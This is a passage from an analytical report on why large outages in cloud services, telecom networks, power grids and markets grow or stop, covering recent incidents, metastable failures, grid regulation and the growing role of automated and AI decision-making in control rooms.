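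Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* reports that a separate barrier meant to contain the failure also failed, which let a regional problem become global.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* dates the main impact from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day. Engineers took until 19:20 to establish that the problem was missing servers and not a surge in traffic. They first reversed the faulty change 12 hours after that, on part of the capacity.

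People Matters' *Over 80 pc of servers were down at peak of global outage* gives two reasons for the delay. Microsoft had not designed its automatic recovery for such a broad failure, and its usual tools could not quickly undo a change that was months old. Working through the servers in groups, engineers had to take each one out of service, restart it, install the correction, restart it again and return it to use.

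The responders also had trouble keeping track of what they knew. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* describes internal memos, first reported by Reuters, in which an executive called the response a "fog of war". Staff had exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats, and the diagnostic data was scattered across several systems. Unlike the Ohio operators in 2003, who had too few alarms to see the problem, Microsoft's engineers had plenty of data but no shared understanding of the outage.

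The table compares the cases. "Restored" means that most of the affected service had returned, except for AWS, where it means the whole disruption had ended.

| Outage | Time to spread | Time to find the cause | Time until restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1990 | Minutes | Hours | About 9 hours |
| Facebook, 2021 | Minutes | Not published | About 6 hours |
| Rogers, 2022 | 15 minutes | About 14 hours | About 26 hours |
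| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | Within 78 minutes | Days for many machines |
| AWS, 2025 | Immediate for the database | 50 minutes | 14.5 hours |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Minutes | About 2.3 hours | About 3.2 hours |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Under 2 hours | At least 3 hours | About 24 hours |

### Overloads that outlast their cause

Several of these outages continued after the original fault had gone. Bronson and colleagues named this pattern "metastable failure" in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A trigger, such as a brief loss of capacity, overloads the system, and some reaction to the overload creates enough extra work to sustain it even after the trigger is removed.

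The most familiar such reaction is the retry. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests per second and its customers send 700. If a request goes unanswered for a few seconds, the customer's software gives up on it and tries again, up to three attempts in all.

1. Normally every request succeeds the first time, so the load is 700.
2. A fault stops the service for a minute. Every request now uses all three attempts, and the load rises to 2,100.
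3. The fault ends and the full capacity returns, but the load is still more than twice that. The service falls behind and spends its time on requests whose senders have already given up. Almost nothing succeeds, so the retries continue.

Once broken, the service recovers without help only if it receives fewer than 333 new requests per second, because three attempts at each then add up to less than 1,000. At 700 requests per second, it can stay healthy or stay broken, depending only on its recent history. If it is broken, engineers must turn away more than half of the customers, wait for the queue to clear, and readmit them gradually.

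Deliberately turning away some customers' requests to save the system is the closest computing parallel to manual load shedding. Texas operators cut load in 2021 to prevent a collapse, whereas network engineers usually turn away requests after one, which shortens the outage but doesn't make it less widespread. Turning away a request also does less harm than cutting off someone's heating in a freeze, so engineers have less reason to hesitate once they know what is wrong.

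The overloaded lease software at AWS fits the definition of a metastable failure well. The trigger, the loss of the database, ended at 2:25 a.m., but the software made no progress until engineers restricted its work almost two hours later. At Microsoft, recovering servers received a backlog of traffic and stopped responding again. Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365大規模障害、なぜ復旧に時間がかかった？* (2026) reports that engineers limited the amount and type of traffic these servers received and restored service in stages. This was only partly a metastable failure because the hidden defect was still present.

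Engineers often restrict load as a precaution too. Rogers limited how fast phones could reconnect, to avoid a flood of registrations. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025) describes the recovery from an October 2025 outage of Microsoft's Azure Front Door service as "gradual by design". Engineers can also add capacity, as Cloudflare did when a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its customer dashboard ten minutes after the main traffic had recovered.

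Retries can also spread an overload to other companies. During the Facebook outage, Martinho and Strickx saw DNS services worldwide handling about 30 times as many queries as usual, because apps and people kept trying to reach Facebook. Cloudflare's DNS service had enough spare capacity to absorb the surge, but a service running close to its limits might have failed.

### Counting who ends outages

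In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang and colleagues identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations from public incident reports. They judged that at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable. In more than half of the 22 failures, engineers recovered by reducing the load directly. Organisations choose which incidents to describe in public, and they are more likely to describe those that lasted long enough to need people, so an overload that automatic throttling ended in two minutes would rarely appear.

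This problem is smaller in older telephone statistics because US companies had to report every large outage to the regulator. In *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* (1997), Kuhn analysed two years of these reports, from 1992 to 1994, and measured each cause by number of outages and by customer-minutes.

| Cause | Share of outages | Share of customer-minutes |
|---|---|---|
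| Human error | 49% | 28% |
| Hardware | 19% | 7% |
| Software | 14% | 2% |
| Natural events | 11% | 18% |
| Overload | 6% | 44% |
| Vandalism | 1% | 1% |

An average overload caused about 50 times as many customer-minutes of outage as an average software failure. Kuhn credited the network's reliability partly to switches that detect and correct their own errors and route calls around trouble, and partly to people who could step in, although people also caused about half the outages. The period begins after the AT&T failure of 1990, and a single event of that size would have raised the software share considerably.

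Comparable figures for today's cloud services are harder to find. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* cites a count by Control Plane, which sells cloud software, of 62 major outages at four large providers since January 2020 and 18 between January and 10 November 2026. If the 62 include the 18, there were about 7 a year through 2025, then 18 in just over 10 months. Better tracking could explain some of the rise. The count gives causes and durations but, like the blackout records, doesn't show whether a person or a program ended each outage.

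### When an outage disables other responders' tools

An outage at one company can slow repairs at another. The stopped-growth model treats each incident separately, as if responders can always use their phones, passwords and screens. This is reasonable for most of the record because outages usually happen one at a time.

Large providers now supply many of the tools that responders use:

- Rogers carried traffic for hospitals, banks, governments and energy companies, as well as for other telecom companies that used its network to run their own.
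- During the AWS outage, customers could not open support cases for almost three hours. The messaging service Signal was also down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.
- Cloudflare's login page depended on one of the services that had failed, so most customers could not sign in to change their settings. Many companies also use Cloudflare to control staff access to internal software, and their employees could not log in to it.
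- The Microsoft services affected in 2026 included Defender, which companies use to detect attacks, and Intune, which they use to manage their computers. Some British police forces lost email and online crime reporting.

Suppose two companies have unrelated failures at noon, and each company's team needs four hours to fix its own. If the teams can work independently, both companies are running again by 4 p.m. If the second team needs the first company's service to sign in, it can't start until 4 p.m. and finishes at 8 p.m. If each team depends on the other company's service, neither can start until someone finds another way in, such as the competitors' SIM cards used at Rogers.

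Outages sometimes overlap by chance. On 13 November 2026, the second day of the Microsoft outage, a router replacement overloaded a system at the FAA, the US aviation regulator. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) calls the result the longest nationwide halt to flights in 25 years. Neither event is known to have delayed the other's repair. No company in these cases has published an estimate of how much longer its recovery took because another organization's service was down, so the size of the effect is unknown.

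The direction of the effect is clearer. Typical repair times come mostly from incidents in which everyone else's systems worked, so they will underestimate how long repairs take when several large failures happen at once. For example, a power company might be unable to reach its field crews by phone during a blackout, when it most needs to send them out. Here the records do contain a hidden human condition of the kind the claim describes, although it concerns the length of outages more than their spread.

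### Whether staged rollouts limit the extent

People can best limit the extent of a network outage before it starts. In a staged rollout, a company installs a change on a few machines and watches them before installing it on more. If the first machines fail, someone stops the rollout and the outage stays small. CrowdStrike did not stage its update, but after the outage it said it would stage updates of this type.

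Staging works only if the fault appears early, and in several of these cases it did not. Microsoft's change took weeks to reach every server, but the defect required a combination of conditions that arose only months later. Cloudflare was updating its database in stages, and the mixture of old and new parts caused the intermittent failures that misled its engineers. At Rogers, the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade caused the outage. Rogers had rated the upgrade as high risk, but its scoring method counted earlier successes and had lowered the sixth phase to low risk, so it did not require laboratory testing or senior approval. The sixth phase was in fact riskier than the earlier ones.

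These cases can't show how often staging succeeds. A company has little reason to publish a report about a rollout that someone stopped after ten machines crashed, so staging's successes are as hard to count as those of grid operators.

Security work pushes companies to shorten rollout stages. Cloudflare sends out its bot file every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. Microsoft employees complained in internal memos that an urgent correction in a separate incident took five or six days to reach every server, and one executive now wants urgent security fixes in place worldwide within an hour. That would protect customers sooner but leave people at most an hour to notice a faulty fix.

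The large outages therefore support premise 1 mainly for duration. AWS's automation could not repair the record it had emptied, and Microsoft's automatic recovery could not cope with so many failed servers, so neither outage had an obvious end without people. People had much less influence on how far a fault spread once it had started. The exceptions were CrowdStrike's withdrawal of its faulty update after 78 minutes and partial measures like Cloudflare's. A tail fitted to the number of customers affected already describes failures that spread at machine speed, so it needs little correction for the loss of human responders, unless they had been stopping many rollouts that nobody recorded. A tail fitted to customer-hours could need a large correction because customer-hours also depend on how long an outage lasts.

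## Which decisions are automated and which are reserved for people

Premise 3, that automation removes or weakens the human response, is only partly true so far. On high-voltage grids, people still make most of the decisions that can stop a slow cascade. Software has taken over more of the work on local distribution lines and in computing, and it increasingly generates recommendations for grid operators.

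### Who decides at each speed

The table sorts the main grid decisions by how much time they allow.

| Time available | Decision | Who decides in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Clearing short circuits, automatic load shedding, separating regions | Relays, with settings that engineers chose in advance |
| Seconds to minutes | Balancing supply and demand | Automatic generation control, with an operator watching |
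| Seconds to minutes | Controlling voltage | Automatic regulators at power stations, and operators who switch reactors by hand |
| Seconds to minutes | Isolating a fault on a distribution line | Software at some utilities, a dispatcher at others |
| Minutes to hours | Routine changes in power station output | Market software in much of the United States, which operators can override |
| Minutes to hours | Emergency redispatch and import cuts | Operators |
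| Minutes to hours | Switching transmission lines and busbars | Operators |
| Minutes to hours | Manual load shedding | Operators |
| Hours | Restoring supply after a blackout | Operators and field crews |

The fastest decisions are barely relevant to premise 3, because people never made them at that speed. Relays make these decisions, and the historical record already includes the relays' successes and mistakes.

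Distribution lines have changed more. When a tree falls on one, sensors show which switches the fault current passed through. Software can then open the switches on either side of the damage and connect the healthy sections to a neighboring line within a minute or so. Some utilities let the software act alone, while others have it propose a plan for a dispatcher to approve. According to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, grid operators have also begun to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Faster isolation on a distribution line mostly shortens or prevents outages affecting a few thousand customers, far below the 140,000 at which Nesti and colleagues' fitted tail begins.

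Voltage control is moving the same way, now that the Iberian panel has called for automatic switching of reactors.

Routine dispatch automates part of the slow phase. US market software recalculates the output of power stations about every five minutes and sends out new targets. If a line nears a limit included in the software, the next set of targets will usually relieve it without anyone having to notice. Operators deal with what the software does not handle, such as a limit that has just changed or a shortage too large for the remaining power stations to cover.

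Operators still decide, among other things, when to shed load manually and cut imports, the actions that worked in the best-documented saves. In the stopped-growth model, software has added to *a*, the rate at which causes other than people stop growth, more than it has replaced *h*, the rate at which people stop it.

### What North American rules require

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires companies that run transmission lines, companies that balance supply and demand, and the regional coordinators to staff their real-time control positions with certified operators. Certification requires operators to show competence in subjects that include emergency operations. An uncertified person may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who remains ultimately responsible for it.

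A program can't hold a system operator's certificate, because both the definition approved in 2005 and the proposed revision in NERC's *Definition of System Operator* (2010) describe a system operator as "an individual at a control center". But the credentials standard restricts only what uncertified personnel may do and has no provision on software. A company that let a program switch lines while a certified operator watched would therefore not obviously break the standard, though leaving the control room empty would break it.

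NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires a transmission company to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions to others, such as power stations and local distribution companies. Recipients must comply unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command from operating personnel, so an order like the ones that disconnected customers in Texas must come from a person.

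The company's own actions have no such restriction. When a line or voltage exceeds its limit, the company must start a prepared plan, and NERC accepts the settings of automatically switched equipment and voltage-control devices as evidence that it did. A company could therefore automate much of its own switching without changing this standard.

The same standard requires companies to assess real-time conditions at least every 30 minutes. People had less time than that to respond in Italy in 2003 and in the US Southwest in 2011, so a company could comply fully and still discover a problem too late to respond.

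Load shedding is the decision most clearly reserved for people. NERC's emergency standard, EOP-011, requires transmission companies to plan for manual load shedding that operators control and can carry out quickly enough for the emergency. The plans must also overlap as little as possible with automatic load shedding, which addresses the problem seen in Texas, where the two competed for circuits. The requirement does not prohibit adding an automatic scheme alongside the manual one, as Con Edison proposed after 1977.

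Regulators don't seem to be planning for unstaffed control rooms. AESO's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, the version for Alberta, Canada, takes effect in July 2029 at the earliest and still requires certified people in real-time positions.

The people supervising an automated system may not notice when it misbehaves. After the 2003 blackout, the Task Force urged NERC to have grid companies train operators, their supervisors and computer support staff to recognise abnormal behavior in automated systems. FERC cited that advice in a later rulemaking on training standards. Operators who supervise software that switches lines would need this training even more than the Ohio operators did, because the Ohio software only displayed alarms.

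It is also unclear who is responsible for the software's mistakes. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a company faces the same penalties when AI, rather than a person, makes a decision that violates a reliability standard. Companies that update their models often may also struggle to meet NERC's cybersecurity rules, which require them to control changes to critical systems.

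According to Mondaq, no state utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations as of August 2026. Only Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry. It covered forecasting, procurement and planning, none of which involves switching a line or disconnecting a customer.

### What European rules require

The EU's 2017 network code on electricity emergency and restoration requires each transmission company to have a defence plan that combines automatic schemes with procedures for staff. The automatic schemes include underfrequency load shedding, and the procedures include manually disconnecting customers when necessary to keep an emergency from spreading. "Manual" implies that a person decides when to disconnect customers, but the code doesn't limit how far that person may rely on software.

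The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if a company uses it as a safety component in electricity supply or in critical digital infrastructure. EU lawmakers have postponed the duties that follow from this classification to December 2027.

A relay that follows fixed rules written by engineers is not an AI system under the Act, so most of today's machine-speed decisions fall outside it. The Act's preamble also describes "safety components" narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. A learning program that sheds load in an emergency would probably qualify, but one that sets power station output all day might not, even though its mistakes could start a cascade.

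For systems that do qualify, the supplier must make human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

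None of this requires a person to approve each action, which would be impractical for fast decisions. A stop button doesn't help much with those either. The fast phase of the 2006 European disturbance lasted 26 seconds, only about long enough for someone to notice that software is behaving oddly. Human oversight could be valuable for slow decisions such as redispatch, because an operator would have time to compare the software's choice with other evidence before overriding it.

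### AI in grid control rooms

Most AI in control rooms in late 2026 makes forecasts or recommendations. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes decision-support systems that could give operators recommendations in real time. Operators would still make the decisions, but could make them faster and with better information.

ERCOT's work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is further from real-time control. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that the work applies machine learning to interconnection planning, the studies that determine whether the grid can take a new power station or large customer. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission has broader aims. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the mission funds tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, as well as faster interconnection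 studies.

The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing AI tools from Amazon Web Services on simulated emergencies. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* explains that the tools combine learned patterns with explicit knowledge of grid physics because language models sometimes invent answers. The tools could, for example, help operators decide how to shut off power during wildfires. Todd Hay, a researcher at the laboratory, says the aim is to "augment human oversight" without overwhelming operators with information.

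European grid companies have also mostly tested AI as an adviser. TenneT's GridOptions software proposes switching plans for the next day's congestion and leaves the choice to operators. TenneT and RTE, the French transmission company, also take part in AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on how people and AI could work together to run grids, railways and air traffic.

EPRI's SAFERai.power initiative plans to write a common framework for the risks of AI in utility operations, including levels of autonomy and the safeguards for each. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists more than 25 founding members, among them NERC, MISO, PJM and Con Edison. These organisations have probably not given AI much autonomy yet, since they are still defining its levels.

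But advice can change how operators respond even if they keep all the authority. In the earlier example, operators are confused and never act in 20% of incidents. Suppose an AI adviser doubles their stopping rate in the other incidents, from 0.08 to 0.16 per minute, but its mistakes raise the share in which they never act to 30%. Cascades above 300 MW become about 15% less common, but those above 3,000 MW become about 18% more common, because nearly all of these larger cascades come from incidents in which nobody acts.

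These numbers are invented, but they show why a trial could mislead a utility. Large cascades are rare, so the utility would mostly see its operators handling ordinary incidents faster. To find out whether the adviser was safe, the utility would have to test operators on incidents the adviser gets wrong and count how many operators notice the error.

AI advice to one grid operator can also cause trouble for neighboring operators. In thousands of simulations, RAND found that a grid's overall performance began to decline as more of its operators used AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand and respond to the unexpected ones. Operators in 2003 and 2011 knew too little about what their neighbors were doing, even though they had only human decisions to follow.

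Some AI already adjusts electricity demand without waiting for the control room. One application controls heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, and another moves electricity use to cheaper hours, for example by delaying a washing machine. RAND's researchers modeled both for a bitterly cold week in Europe. Adjusting heating and cooling more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Moving use to cheaper hours also improved reserves but had little effect on prices. Extra reserves let operators cover a larger shortfall before they have to disconnect anyone, so this kind of automation supports the case against premise 4.

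Utilities may still come to rely too heavily on such tools. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a New York audit of utilities' AI use that cites "growing dependency" as a risk. This fits Bainbridge's old warning about fading skills.

### Learning agents in RTE's competitions

Programs that run a whole grid by themselves exist only in simulation. The best-known come from *Learning to Run a Power Network*, a series of competitions that RTE started in 2019. Entrants submit an agent, a program that observes a simulated grid and chooses actions. Most of the successful agents use reinforcement learning.

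In the first competition, agents ran a grid for several simulated days and could act every five minutes. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) explains that they had to clear overloads before the lines disconnected and set off a cascade. Operators now make slow-phase decisions like these.

Agents scored well by keeping flows on the lines low, and scored zero if the network failed. The seven best entries beat the organisers' simple baselines. They used a mix of reinforcement learning, hand-written expert rules and tree search (looking ahead through sequences of actions). Reinforcement learning gave the best results. The winning agent first learned by imitation and then improved by trial and error.

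The grid had 20 lines, 11 loads and 5 generators. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that a 2020 grid had 59 lines, 37 loads and 22 generators. Those 59 lines are still about a third of the number in the 118-bus test grid that Wang and colleagues used. National grids have thousands of lines.

A later competition in 2020 had one track for robustness and another for adaptability. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reports that a baseline program built from expert rules scored 25 points for robustness, where the maximum was 100. About 15 participants beat it. Teams from Baidu, Huawei, State Grid of China and the research institute Geirina took the top four places on both tracks, in that order. Baidu and Huawei had little experience with electricity. Agents that had trained against a simulated opponent were more robust.

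Beating a rule-based program doesn't show that the agents would beat a trained operator. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) adds that researchers often tailor their methods partly to a particular competition. An agent tuned this way might do much worse on a different grid, or on the same grid after the company built a few new lines.

The agents also have to learn from simulated failures. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out that reinforcement learning needs trial and error, which nobody can allow on a physical grid. An agent therefore gets no practice with failures the simulator leaves out, such as a hidden relay defect that the simulator's designers didn't know about.

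The competitions' average scores are the wrong measure of an agent's effect on the largest blackouts. They reward an agent for doing well on ordinary days, but the size of the largest blackouts depends on its rare failures. To be 95% sure that an agent would black out the grid on fewer than 1 day in 1,000, a grid company would have to run it for about 3,000 independent test days without a single blackout. A simulator could easily produce that many days, but it would be harder to make them realistic, with storms, dead alarms and wrong measurements occurring about as often as they do on a real grid.

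### Autonomy levels in telecom

Telecom networks have long rerouted traffic around failed equipment automatically. People still make many of the changes to how equipment is configured, and one such change brought down Rogers' network in 2022. Telecom companies now want software to make more of these changes.

TM Forum, an industry association, grades networks from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where software does. At level 2 software carries out actions, but people analyse problems and decide what to do. At level 3 they share this work with software. At level 4 software analyses and decides, and people mostly set its goals. Premise 3 would therefore become true at level 4, for whatever task the company had graded.

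China Mobile, among others, set 2025 as its target year for level 4. Such targets are hard to interpret because a company can reach different levels for different tasks. It might let software put radio masts into sleep mode at night to save energy, a decision with limited consequences, while engineers still handle every fault in the core network. Claims about levels would be more informative about large outages if they listed the actions software can take without approval and how many customers each could affect.

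Even real level 4 software might not have helped Rogers much, because a program that relied on the failed management network would have lost access along with the engineers.

### Agents in cloud operations

Cloud providers give software far more authority than grid companies do. Ordinary automation emptied AWS's address record and moved Microsoft's Teams traffic without AI or human approval.

More recently, providers have begun to sell AI agents that investigate incidents by reading logs, looking for recent changes and suggesting a likely cause. When AWS introduced its DevOps Agent in late 2025, the agent proposed repairs for an engineer to carry out. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can wait for approval or act on its own, depending on how the customer sets it up. General claims that these agents speed up recovery come from the companies that sell them and are partly marketing.

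An agent with no authority to act could still shorten some outages considerably. Halving the time needed to find the cause would have saved about 7 of the 26 hours at Rogers and a little over 1 of the 3.2 hours at Cloudflare, but only 25 minutes of the 14.5 hours at AWS. These are upper estimates, because an agent would need access to the logs, which Rogers's own staff lacked at first.

Cloud engineers have no equivalent of NERC's certificate, and each company largely decides which repairs need human approval. A customer can let an agent make repairs without approval by changing a setting. Human intervention could therefore disappear from cloud operations much faster than from the grid, and outage records would not show when that happened.

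## What happened where machine-speed decisions replaced people

Stock and futures exchanges let software make routine trading decisions long before cloud companies sold AI agents, so they have the longest record of what happens when people no longer set the pace of decisions. A market crash can also grow much as a blackout does, because a sale lowers the price, which triggers more sales. In the stopped-growth model, the weight of the tail depends on the ratio of the stopping rate to the growth rate, and automation has changed both rates in markets.

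### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. a US fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) wrote in their final report that the program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and resells within seconds, bought some of the contracts and began selling them to each other. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

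By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Investors reducing their holdings had sold about 80,000 contracts net, while those adding to theirs had bought only 50,000. The price fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41, then another 1.7% in 15 seconds, roughly nine times as fast.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. CME, the exchange that runs this market, designed it to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Traders could enter new orders during the pause. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then rose, even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51.

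CME Group (2010) credits the pause with starting the recovery. The company has an interest in saying so, but slides from the SEC and CFTC (2010) also show the rebound starting at the Stop Logic pause. This evidence is strong but circumstantial, because we can't know what would have happened without the pause. The recovery was incomplete. FIA, a futures industry association, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but that far fewer orders were waiting to trade than before.

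A five-second pause is too short for anyone to investigate a crash, but trading programs and a few alert traders could submit orders in that time. An exchange can therefore build in a useful pause that starts automatically.

Pauses worsened the fall in individual shares that afternoon. Many trading firms had set their software to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the situation. As these firms withdrew, some shares had almost no buyers left, and orders traded at placeholder prices that were never meant to be used. Regulators counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Unlike the pause in E-Mini trading, which applied to buyers and sellers alike, the firms' separate pauses removed buyers who could have slowed the fall.

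### When a trading pause works

In June 2010, the SEC approved rules that extended automatic pauses to individual shares. All US exchanges had to halt a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

China had less success with a market-wide pause, which it introduced on 4 January 2016 and suspended four days later. A 5% move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 7 January the index reached both limits within half an hour of opening. China's securities regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it starts.

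In the model, a pause holds the growth rate at zero while buyers return, but an approaching pause can raise that rate. Whether a pause improves the ratio therefore depends on its design. The US and Chinese cases are good evidence that both outcomes are possible, but they are too few to show how often each occurs.

An exchange can stop trading because most trades can wait. Supply and demand on a power grid have to balance every second, so operators have no equivalent of a five-second halt. They can disconnect load, which cuts people off, or split the grid, which risks doing so. Computer networks are closer to markets in this respect, since engineers can hold back requests while servers recover.

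### Knight Capital, 2012

Software can also lose money quickly without any cascade. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's 2013 order against the company traces the loss to new trading code that a technician had installed on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, customer orders activated an old function that could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. While processing 212 small customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades.

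Knight's systems had sent 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there too. Like some of the grid operators in the famous blackouts, the engineers had time to act but made the problem worse.

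Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. If a person or a program had stopped trading after five minutes, the loss might have been closer to $50 million. The company had set a $2 million limit on the account that held the unwanted shares but not linked that limit to any automatic control.

At Knight, one bad trade did not cause the next, so the loss grew at a roughly constant rate. If errors like this are equally likely to be stopped in any given minute, their sizes follow an exponential distribution, without the heavy tail that appears when losses grow in proportion to their current size. Knight is clear evidence that automation can raise the cost of a slow human response, but weaker evidence about cascades.

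### Price events too fast for people

The study closest to a direct test of the tail is *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), a preprint by the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues that became a *Scientific Reports* article in 2013. They searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for crashes and spikes lasting less than 1.5 seconds and found 18,520, or more than ten per trading day across the whole market.

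The statistics changed at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes, close to the time people need to recognise a situation and react. A power law fitted the sizes of the slower events well, but fitted poorly once the researchers included the faster ones. They interpreted this as an abrupt change from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined four volatile months and blamed the crashes on market rules instead. Those rules allowed a trader to send a large order straight through one exchange's waiting orders, even when other exchanges might have absorbed part of it. One such order can move a price many times within milliseconds, without many programs reacting to each other.

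In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) compared these events across several years and found that liquidity, the supply of waiting orders, played the dominant role in causing them. They also describe intervention at this speed as extremely difficult, which is consistent with part of Johnson's account, but their result suggests that a thin market may matter more than the absence of people.

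The study is good evidence that some price moves now develop too fast for people to stop, but it only weakly supports the claim that automation has made the largest crashes larger or more common. Nobody can respond within 650 milliseconds, whatever caused the price to move, so the fast events have no comparison group in which people could have intervened. A distribution that stops following a power law may also contain fewer very large events than the power law predicts.

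### Data centres that left the grid together

Power grids have a better-documented case of machine-speed decisions with shared effects. Data centres protect their computers by switching to batteries or generators when grid voltage dips. Switching makes sense for each data centre, but it can remove a large block of demand from the grid at once.

On 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia. The line's relays cleared the short circuit and then, as designed, tried reconnecting the line in case the fault had gone. The fault was still there, and three attempts at each end of the line produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

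NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that many data centres counted these voltage dips. A typical setting switched a building to backup power after three dips in a minute and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this a "3 strikes you're out" approach. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid, out of a total loss of about 1,500 MW.

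The buildings had different equipment and somewhat different settings, but they were similar enough to act together. Frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, but voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators switched off equipment that had been supporting it. Most of the demand stayed off the grid for hours because people had to reconnect it. NERC would not necessarily want software to reconnect it faster, since a sudden return of so much demand could unbalance the grid again.

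A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025. The third and largest came on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230,000-volt line out of service in the same area. PJM, the regional grid operator, says 2,970 MW of data-centre demand left the grid first. With less power flowing, voltage rose, which drove another 1,099 MW onto backup power. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two waves. These figures are preliminary.

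The second wave made this a small cascade. Like the much larger cascade in Iberia, it was driven by rising voltage. Each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of about 0.37 MW in the second. That is well below the critical value of 1, above which each wave could be larger than the last, and PJM reported no third wave. If the amount of equally sensitive demand tripled and nothing else changed, the same crude calculation would give 1.1.

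PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes; the standard allows 30. Their response helped the recovery but came too late to reduce the first wave. Because the data centres kept running on backup power, a record of customers who lost supply might show no outage.

When controllers share settings, the first loss is larger and happens too fast for people to stop. In the worked example with people present, a cascade that starts 2.5 times larger is more than three times as likely to exceed any given large size, even if growth and stopping are unchanged. There is strong evidence that similar controllers act together, because it has happened three times in one area and investigators know how it happened. None of the three events became a blackout, so they are much weaker evidence about the largest losses.

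Regulators have moved more slowly than data centres have grown. NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026). In January 2026 it published a second review, about similar behavior at cryptocurrency mines. In May its *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) reported that utilities generally had no adequate process for handling the risk. It listed seven "essential actions", including better models of how data centres respond to faults and direct communication between data centres and control rooms. Utilities had to report their progress but faced no penalty for not taking the actions.

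FERC ordered enforceable standards on 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event. NERC had until 31 December to submit the first set, but PJM does not expect rules on how long data centres must stay connected through a voltage disturbance until 2027. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that in November PJM asked FERC to approve its own rules for this, citing the July event.

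### Larger steps in RAND's simulated grid

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) found that a simulated grid performed worse as more operators gained AI. It is a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed. Its "operators" are companies that run power stations or supply groups of customers, not control-room operators.

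The simulation picks one company at a time. That company chooses a level of output or consumption at random, with better-paying levels much more likely. The simulation then scores the whole grid, and the score falls if costs rise or supply and demand don't match. Each run repeats this 1,000 times.

Tapia and colleagues tested four advantages of AI separately. For each advantage, they did 50 runs at each of seven levels of adoption, about 1,400 in all.

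| Advantage of AI | How the model represents it | Result as adoption spread |
|---|---|---|
| More options | AI companies can choose any level, and others only levels near their current one | More runs fell to a much worse score |
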